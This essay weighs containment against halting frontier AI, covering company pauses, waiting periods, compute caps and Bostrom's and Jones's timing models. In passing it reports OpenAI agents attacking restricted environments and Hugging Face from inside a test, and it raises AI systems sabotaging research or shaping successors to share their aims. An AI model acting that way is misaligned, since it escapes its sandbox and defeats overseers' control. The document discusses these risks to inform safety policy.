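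This is a good answer to the claim that a slowdown would stop medical progress, but it doesn't apply to patients whose diseases only a stronger model could cure, and it is hard to say how many of them there are. It also works better for limits on training than for limits on release. Delaying a training run takes no product away from anyone. But Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at flagging misuse, so people who could benefit from those models have to wait.

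### Lost revenue

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, the first time for two weeks in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the security requirements OpenAI introduced at that time took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Many research jobs stayed paused beyond the two weeks, until engineers upgraded the systems that ran them.

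OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company used the pause to fix flaws that its agents had found while attacking its restricted environments.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions, so the pause also made software outside OpenAI safer.

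The two pauses totaled 25 days. Their effect on revenue is hard to see from outside because OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout.

Anthropic has told investors that caution may cost them money. Its prospectus, a document American companies must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi partly agrees, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances.

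Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what investors thought delaying its next model would cost. The shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay.

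### Lost lead over rivals

A company that holds back a model gives its competitors time to catch up. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. The delay did not fully contain the model. According to the same commentary, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

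In the delay announced on 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of specialists to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

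Outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to begin. Anthropic did state in its prospectus that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone something, but this does not establish that the run would otherwise have been ready in November.

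An embedded evaluator could check such dates if the company shared its plans. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff about the speed of research.

A slowdown might erode the United States' lead less than Anthropic's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. This would protect Anthropic less against OpenAI and Google, which are close to the frontier themselves. The article also predicts that American companies would lose some revenue in a slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

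### Safety research that needs stronger models

Some safety research is only possible, or is much more useful, with models close to the dangerous level. An early pause would leave researchers studying systems that may differ greatly from the ones that worry them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack essay, argues that pausing too early would freeze development when safety work achieves comparatively little and would prevent people from learning when the critical period will come. It argues instead for restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

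Stronger models may also do some of the safety work. OpenAI expects models to perform most security work soon, including defending against other models. Westover acknowledges that it might be better to continue until AI can help secure companies' systems and pause then, but he still wants to start slowing down now.

Companies can reduce this burden by exempting safety research from their restrictions. After the August pause, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its secured systems. But the exemption has to be limited to actual safety research. Research that makes a model follow instructions better, for instance, may make it both safer and more capable, and a company that wants to move faster has a reason to call it safety research.

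### Waiting periods

A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement without restricting most other uses of AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants Congress to impose a longer period on all frontier developers, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

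During the waiting period, developers have to use an older model for capability research while people study the new one. Amodei compares this period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks whether the company observes the 14 days, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. A legal rule with auditors would deal with the first problem but not the second, because an auditor would still have to judge what each piece of research was for.

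Researchers at the AI Futures Project have proposed much longer periods. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow development and also delay when AI systems could sabotage the research or shape the next model to share their aims. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on AI research that uses any model made after January 2026.

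### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use for training or research. One advantage is that an auditor can count chips and hours more easily than judge how dangerous a model is.

Lifland and colleagues would set minimum shares for how a company uses its computing power. A company might have to devote at least 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, and few companies would want to publish discoveries that help their rivals build stronger models. Raising the share for customers to 100% would amount to a complete pause.

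Westover would cap the computing power for AI research directly, at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on research computing with a tax below the cap that rises as companies use more. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. A separate limit on each training run would make evasion harder. An earlier proposal, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have banned the development of AI systems above a worldwide computing limit.

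The LessWrong forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting a company's research computing to a tenth would slow takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, by a factor of about six, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. The estimate assumes that the company cuts computing for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion. A takeoff that would have lasted four months would then last about two years.

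Governments could also limit how fast computing power grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, the time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need computing power. Both inputs therefore depend on the growth of computing power. If g(H) is the growth rate of the time horizon and g(C) that of computing power, then

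g(H) = k × g(C),

where k is a constant. Halving g(C) halves g(H), so a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable, because it rules out AI that improves itself rapidly through better software alone. If such improvement is possible, slower growth in computing power would buy less time than the formula implies.

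Under a compute cap, chips that a company is barred from using for research can still serve customers, so existing products could become more widely available and revenue might even rise for a while. But the company would lose more of its lead, and safety researchers would have to wait longer for stronger models.

### Estimates of the delay

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much time Anthropic's measures would buy, using two milestones. The first is an AI system as good at AI research as the best people, which would fully automate that research. The second is a system that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

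| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

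These are medians of wide distributions, and the assumptions favour the waiting periods. For the longer period, Lifland assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A law that came later, or covered only major new models, would have less effect. For the 14-day rule, he assumes it stays in force throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

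The later milestone moves further because using old models holds researchers back more as progress speeds up. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every four months. A 14-day-old model is then about 8% below the newest one, and researchers lose little by using it. If progress accelerates until the measure doubles every 14 days, a model of that age is only half as capable as the newest one.

The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, but much of the evidence is not public. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that this feedback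 would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, using an older model for research would slow progress less than Lifland estimates, but there would also be less danger of a sudden acceleration.

Forecasters also disagree about the starting date. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's figure.

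### Why six weeks can buy two or three days

The delay affects one pretraining run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep looking for better algorithms, running smaller experiments and improving existing models through reinforcement learning. The January run will benefit from what they learn, so it can produce a better model than the November run would have, or reach the same level sooner.

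The pretraining delay also happens only once. It ends in January and leaves no restriction behind, whereas a waiting period slows each round of AI research for as long as the rule lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions under which a limit on training compute leads to unusually fast progress later: the limit must end suddenly or companies must evade it, and developers must be able to return to roughly where they would have been. Both conditions apply fairly well to a single postponed run. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if a government suddenly lifted a compute cap, which is a reason to raise such caps gradually.

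Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile.ru. He and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's disadvantage against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Containment can therefore take weeks off a company's lead while delaying dangerous capabilities by only days.

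But the main purpose of this delay was to let Anthropic improve the security around the new model's weights before those weights existed, rather than to gain time. If the work prevents a theft, it will have been worth much more than two or three days.

### Are the sacrifices trivial?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic is offering almost no slowdown. He earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day rule, he raised the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

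He calculates that the rule gains 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, with a 14-day wait for each generation. He considers this optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that six generations are needed. Lifland's estimate of about four weeks supports this view, although it concerns a different endpoint.

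Häggström also objects that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days but will not adopt that period unilaterally. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei answers that six weeks is a long time in a close race. According to WPXI, he says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay could erase half of that lead. This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic is giving up nothing, but a poor one to Häggström's main complaint that the sacrifice adds little safety.

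Lifland is less dismissive, calling the effect of the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and valuing the practice it gives in slowing development this way. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. What Amodei has offered so far falls well short of even his own standard. He argued in September that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk, but by Lifland's estimates, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would provide less than half a year.

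## When the benefit of delay exceeds its cost

Half a year of extra time may be too little, or a ten-year halt too much, depending on how much people lose by waiting and how much danger the wait removes. Philosophers and economists have built models to compare the two. Most use expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as much as the certain loss of 100. Some people reject this method for irreversible outcomes and prefer rules such as maximin, which ranks policies by their worst possible result.

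Even people who accept expected values reach very different answers, mainly because they disagree about whose lives count.

### If all future people count

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delaying technology has an enormous opportunity cost. A civilisation that settled other solar systems could support vast numbers of people, and every delay means some of them never live. He calculated that even if each star supported only ten billion people, delaying the settlement of our supercluster of galaxies by one second would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

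Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose that a civilisation could flourish for L years, that the probability of extinction is P, and that a delay of d years would lower this probability by 0.01. The delay is worthwhile if

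(1 − P + 0.01) × (L − d) > (1 − P) × L.

If L is a billion years and P is 10%, d can be as long as 11 million years. A ten-year halt would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only about a millionth of a percentage point. On this view, the benefits forgone under containment hardly matter, and people should choose whichever policy makes a permanent catastrophe least likely.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects this reasoning. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that speculation about the next few million years should not make their interests count for almost nothing. This is a reasonable objection to the ten-million-year figure, which depends entirely on a civilisation that may never exist. But even if we reject the figure, we still have to work out what pace of AI development is best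 for people alive today, and sometimes they are better off if we wait.

### If only people alive today count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance speed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out how to strike that balance. He leaves consideration of future generations for later work and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great medical advance, everyone now alive will die within roughly a century.

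His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

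(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people could still expect 140 years on average.

Bostrom has since said that he does not mean a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below it. The figure is so high because of the 1,400 years. His general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, then launching is better than never launching if

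x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The table applies this formula to his main case and to a less optimistic one, in which success adds only 20 years.

| Years of life left after success | Highest tolerable risk, same quality of life | Highest tolerable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |

Even 33% is a very high risk, but that figure comes from a choice between developing AI now and never developing it. A patient who can wait a year for a better surgeon should not accept a one-in-three chance of dying in surgery today. The same is true of AI if safety research is making progress.

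### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds a model in which the risk falls over time. It starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of years that a person has left is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live afterwards, multiplied by their chance of reaching the launch and surviving it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens at

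t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is not a positive number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives the following delays.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
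| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting usually causes more deaths than it prevents, and if research is very fast, a short delay is enough. Some launches would still be extremely dangerous after a long delay. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its current level each year, people would launch after nine years at a risk of 19%.

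Bostrom also tries several refinements, which move the best launch date but don't overturn the general pattern. Caring less about distant years favours a longer delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life also favours a longer delay, while a better quality of life after success favours an earlier launch.

In a more important refinement, Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can examine the dangerous system itself. He assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. In this model, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it comes after developers have built the system but before they fully deploy it. In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach that stage sooner.

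Hurrying to build the system and then pausing just before launch conflicts with most pacing proposals, which would slow development before the most dangerous systems exist. It also depends heavily on containment. In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study the system for as long as they like beforehand. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, well before any release, and a thief could steal a finished model's weights during the pause. If studying the system is itself dangerous, developers have less reason to hurry towards it. Westover's cliff analogy also counts against planning a pause for the last moment.

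Bostrom acknowledges some of these difficulties. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He also models a launch decision that depends on safety tests, in which the system launches early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

### A simplified timing rule

A cruder rule makes it easier to see what matters. It is a simplification of the problem Bostrom models, and it counts lives instead of years. Let m be the yearly death rate and P(t) the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens at time t. The share of people alive today who can expect to reach the launch and survive it is

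W(t) = (1 − P(t)) × e^(−mt).

To find when waiting raises this share, we take the derivative:

W′(t) = e^(−mt) × [−P′(t) − m × (1 − P(t))].

This is positive as long as

−P′(t) > m × (1 − P(t)).

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed, since a delay causes deaths only if AI would have prevented them. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that leads to much the same condition.

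About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than 0.72 percentage points a year (0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072). Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if people expect the risk to drop to 9%, but not if they expect it to drop only to 9.5%.

This assumes that a successful launch would prevent every death. Advanced AI would more plausibly prevent only some deaths, and the rest are no reason to hurry. If it would prevent a fraction f of deaths, we replace m with f × m.

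| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Yearly fall in risk that makes waiting worthwhile, at a risk of 10% |
|---|---|
| All | 0.72 percentage points |
| Half | 0.36 percentage points |
| One in ten | 0.07 percentage points |

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can lower these thresholds further. Many of the people who die in a given year are old, and a treatment that cured their disease without reversing ageing might give them another ten years. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Each death from delay would then count for a quarter as much as a death from extinction, and the first threshold in the table would fall from 0.72 to 0.18 points.

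Bostrom's own formula sets a much higher threshold. At a risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year. Most of the difference comes from the death rate he assumes. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but actual death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. For a delay of a few years, the current rate of 0.8% is a better guide. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the current rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to nearly 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it shows that part of the case for haste depends on treating the death rate as constant.

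Under the simplified rule, even a modest reduction in risk would justify the extra year or two of study that Amodei hopes for. If the risk starts at 10%, a two-year delay has to lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points to save as many expected lives as are lost by waiting, even if AI would have prevented every death in those two years. If the delay halved the risk to 5%, it would save more than three times as many expected lives as were lost. But nobody knows whether two years of study would lower the risk that much.

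### How much risk is prosperity worth?

AI could also make people much richer, but that benefit is harder to compare with a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption, the value of what people buy and use, by 10% a year. Each year it is used, it has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use it.

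Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption to be about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. With growth of 10%, it is worth starting to use the AI only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

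As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar matters less to them and their lives become more enjoyable. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing whether a person is rich or poor. If γ is 2 or more, extra consumption loses value so quickly that wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich a person becomes.

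If δ is 1% a year, society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, measured in multiples of today's level. Consumption then has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v equals 7 times consumption, minus 1, and reaches 10 after much less growth.

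| Curvature (γ) | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If δ is 2% a year, society should not use the AI at all, for any of these values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing how sensitive the decision is to the risk. Raising δ from 1% to 2%, a difference no existing test could detect, cuts the recommended period of rapid growth from 40 years to zero.

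Economists often use values of γ above 1, and at those values higher incomes are a poor reason to accept more than a few per cent of extinction risk. This argument against taking the risk is weaker for poor countries. People there value extra income more highly relative to a year of life, so by Jones's reasoning they should accept a higher extinction risk than Americans.

Medicine is the exception. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also lower death rates, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. His conclusion fits Bostrom's. The strongest case for speed depends on AI saving lives that nothing else could save soon, and economic growth adds much less to that case.

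### How much to spend on safety

In this model, society can stop using a dangerous AI but cannot make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

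His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Other assumptions give different amounts:

- If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3% of GDP.
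- If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%.
- If people also care about one future population as large as today's, it is 29.5%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, but it was at least 1% in 65% of them. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

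If Jones is right, containment could cost far more than it does today and still be worthwhile, even if we place no value on future generations. This holds only if the money makes AI safer, and Jones's figure for its effectiveness is an assumption. Some safety work also takes time no matter how much a company spends. It can hire more people to secure its computers, but it may still need a year to learn how a new kind of model behaves.

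### Consent and fairness

Häggström objects to letting calculations like Bostrom's guide policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. He thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable requirement, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

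This is a serious omission, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. The surgery analogy counts against a company or government that would launch superintelligence on its own authority. Consent is also a problem for containment, because continuing under restrictions exposes everyone to whatever risk remains. A halt raises the same problem, since patients who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to wait. But the limited evidence about public opinion favours caution. In the polling that Wiblin cites, far more Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly than too slowly.

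Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to impose such a gamble on them for their own good, even if one could argue that they have not thought it through.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper illustrated the problem of fairness by imagining a government that could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the simplest model, this is as good as a 97% risk of killing everyone, because both give the same average life expectancy. Almost everyone would find this trade monstrous, but the gamble is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people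 object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good replies, but they also imply that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters.

People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. He argues that the best delay is therefore shorter if policy should give priority to the worst off. This argument holds only if they would receive rejuvenation treatments. Other commenters doubted the model's assumption that everyone would get a longer life. If only rich people could afford rejuvenation, poor people would share the risk of extinction but miss most of the benefit.

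### Future generations and doubtful cures

*Full speed ahead!* also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future people, whom his earlier work emphasised. Bostrom told commenters that he does not think the narrower view is the whole truth, but that it can be part of a sensible moral outlook. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

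Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result considerably. One commenter adjusted Bostrom's timing model to suppose that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, purely selfish people would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. Someone could think that halving the risk of extinction is worth a tenth of an already very long life without accepting Bostrom's figure of ten million years.

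The assumption of 1,400 years is also open to doubt. Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously. Two commenters called the figure arbitrary, and one of them guessed that people would live far longer. But the figure could instead be much too high. Nobody has yet shown that medicine can reverse human ageing, and a superintelligence would still need time to test treatments and deliver them to billions of people. A failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if it left people in permanent servitude, and the model omits such outcomes.

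Another commenter asked how likely it is that ordinary medicine, or weaker AI, will extend lives within the next few decades. Bostrom considers this possibility but gives it no probability. He calculates that if deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90% without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than die in ten years at current rates. If specialised medical systems of the kind Suleyman proposes could find most of the cures, people would lose much less if containment delayed the more dangerous general systems.

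### What decides between containment and a halt

The simplified rule can also compare the two policies directly. Suppose that development under containment leads to superintelligence with a risk P꜀ of catastrophe. A halt would postpone it by a further D years and lower the risk to Pₕ. For people alive today, the halt is better if

(1 − Pₕ) × e^(−fmD) > 1 − P꜀.

Suppose a ten-year halt would lower the risk to 2%. This figure is only an example, but it shows how much the other assumptions matter.

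| Whose lives count, and what AI would do for them | The halt is better if the risk under containment exceeds |
|---|---|
| People alive today, and AI would prevent all deaths | 9.5% |
| People alive today, and AI would prevent half of deaths | 5.8% |
| People alive today, and AI would prevent one death in ten | 2.8% |
| All future people | 2% |

These figures suggest how low containment must keep the risk if a halt is possible. Someone who expects AI to end nearly all disease, and who counts only people alive today, can accept a risk several percentage points higher than under a halt. Someone who cares as much about future people as about people alive today should choose whichever policy has the lower risk, however small the difference.

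The result could reverse if either of two further assumptions is false. The first is that the halt ends, since a permanent halt would lose AI's benefits permanently. The second is that the halt makes AI safer. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress even before the most powerful systems exist. But if researchers could learn little without such systems, ten years might leave the risk almost unchanged, and the lives lost to the delay would be lost for nothing. But if Soares is right that security will fail during recursive self-improvement, the chance to study stronger models is worth little, because doing so could itself cause the catastrophe.

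The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly the risk falls under each policy, which nobody has measured. GPT-6 Astra attempted fewer break-ins than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but completed more supply-chain attacks in AISI's. Applying the timing rule requires knowing whether the risk is falling by more or less than about 0.7 points a year, and conflicting results like these do not even establish that it is falling.

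## Decision rules that put the worst case first

The timing rule needs a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes this problem using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People facing a risk can attach a probability to each outcome, as insurers do with car crashes, but under Knightian uncertainty they can list the outcomes and have no basis for the probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone can say.

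Rough bounds on the risk are sometimes enough to decide whether to halt. In the earlier example of a ten-year halt, the halt was better for people alive today whenever the risk under containment exceeded 9.5%. Someone who knows only that this risk lies between 15% and 40% should therefore choose the halt. But a range of 1% to 40% doesn't settle the choice, because it extends to both sides of 9.5%. Someone with that range could treat every outcome as equally likely, but Sunstein calls that assumption arbitrary.

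Another approach is to give the worst outcome extra weight, or to consider only that outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. People may think they should decide pessimistically when they cannot assign precise probabilities, or they may think bad outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are clear.

### Maximin and Rawls's conditions

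Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates it with two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second offer, and most people would too if they didn't know the probabilities.

John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

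- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner turns these conditions into a precautionary principle. When all three hold and the threat is realistic, people should act to avoid the worst case. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful in applying the principle to AI.

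AI development meets the first and third conditions fairly well, but the second is harder to meet. A halt would guarantee people roughly the AI they have now, and someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what more advanced AI could offer. Sunstein makes the same point about AI generally, saying that a policy of eliminating its worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

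The condition is easier to meet when the choice is between containment and unrestricted development, because people give up less by choosing containment. It would deliver many of the same benefits, only later. Gardiner's principle therefore gives stronger support for choosing containment over unrestricted development than for choosing a halt over containment, if containment prevents the worst case.

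### The precautionary principle

Gardiner tried to make an older and vaguer idea precise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Participants at a 1998 conference at Wingspread went further and called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment. Read literally, the Wingspread version would restrict almost everything, including medicines that people need.

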